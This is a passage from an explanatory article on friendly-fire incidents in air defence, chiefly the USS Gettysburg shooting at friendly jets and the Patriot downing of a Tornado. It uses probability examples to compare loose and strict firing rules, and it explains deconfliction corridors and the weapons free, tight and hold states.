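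Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft exchange positions, was also down for about three hours that evening. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that its helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead was having problems too. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. In the example with 202 aircraft, this would mean assuming that none are friendly, so every silent aircraft would have to be an enemy.

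This belief was easier to correct than the Patriot crew's because, investigators found, sailors on watch across the strike group (the carrier and the ships around it) had the information and time to prevent the incident. None of them intervened forcefully enough. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the investigators' conclusion that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent".

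Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of firing, and Gettysburg had launched both missiles within about a minute. Investigators concluded that the admiral in charge should have prevented the second launch. To prevent another launch, an order to stop has to arrive before the next shot, or the crew has to wait for approval before each one.

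Poor preparation made intervention less likely. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had no part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million to correct faults in the ships' combat system and started 15 training initiatives. The case also suggests that more human control, which the Defense Science Board advised, helps only if the people in control have an accurate picture of the situation or know that they lack one.

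### The cost of holding fire

A crew that never fired at an unidentified object would never hit a friend, but it might not survive an attack. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 20 kilometres in 67 seconds. In Iraq, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. The Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times before the Gettysburg incident.

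We can compare two rules in the earlier example. Under the loose rule, the crew fires at every silent aircraft. Under the strict rule, it also requires a second sign of hostility, such as a course straight towards the ship and no answer to a radio call. Assume that one in four silent friends shows this sign, and nine in ten attackers. The number of friendly aircraft stays at 200:

| Hostile aircraft | Silent aircraft that are hostile | Friends the strict rule spares | Attackers it lets through |
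|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 3 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 67% | 3 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 91% | 3 | 4 |

If letting an attacker through is as bad as shooting down a friend, the strict rule is better with fewer than 30 hostile aircraft. If letting one through is ten times as bad, perhaps because the attacker can sink a ship with hundreds of people on board, the loose rule is better with more than three. The second case applies the act, hold or ask rule when holding back is very harmful.

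Crews don't know in advance how many hostile aircraft they will face, and recent attacks can mislead them. After the first missiles arrive, crews can reasonably expect more, but an attack may also put more friendly aircraft in the air. On the night of the Gettysburg incident, the Houthis responded sooner than expected, and the Navy reassigned more of its strike jets to defend the ships. If the numbers of friendly and hostile aircraft both double, a silent aircraft is no more likely to be hostile than before, even if crews feel they are in more danger.

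### Corridors and weapons-control states

Commanders can reduce the need to identify each aircraft by arranging in advance where friendly aircraft will fly. In a reserved corridor, returning aircraft keep to an agreed route, height and speed, and crews on the ground or at sea do not fire into the corridor without further confirmation. This is a form of deconfliction, like the separate directories on a shared server.

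A corridor also makes silence outside it stronger evidence that an aircraft is hostile. If nine in ten of the silent friends are in the corridor and both enemies are outside it, there are on average 0.4 silent friends and 2 enemies outside. The chance that a given silent aircraft there is hostile is then 83%, compared with 33% without the corridor. An enemy that discovers the corridor can use it as cover, so planners have to keep its position secret and change it from time to time.

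Every crew that might fire also has to know about the corridor. The Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures for its return, but the people who wrote them had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles were likely to fly. The British board thought the aircraft might have taken a different route if they had.

*Weapons-control states* are standing orders that set how much evidence a crew needs before it fires. American and other NATO forces use three:

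| State | What a crew may fire at | Effect in the example with two enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything it has not positively identified as friendly | It may fire at all six silent aircraft |
| Weapons tight | Only what it has positively identified as hostile | Silence alone is not enough |
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a formal order | It may not fire at a silent aircraft that isn't attacking |

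A commander can set a different state for each area or type of target and change it as the threat changes. This leaves the choice between a loose and a strict rule to someone with more time and a wider view than a crew with one minute to decide. Weapons tight may be right while hundreds of friends are returning from a raid. Weapons free may be right when reliable information shows that no friends are nearby, though a report to that effect would have been wrong on Gettysburg.

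These orders also depend on correct classification. All three states permit self-defence, and the Patriot crew believed they were shooting at a missile aimed at them, so even weapons hold would probably not have saved the Tornado. The aircraft would have had a better chance if the Patriot computer had used narrower classification criteria, or if the crew had watched its flight path for a few more seconds.
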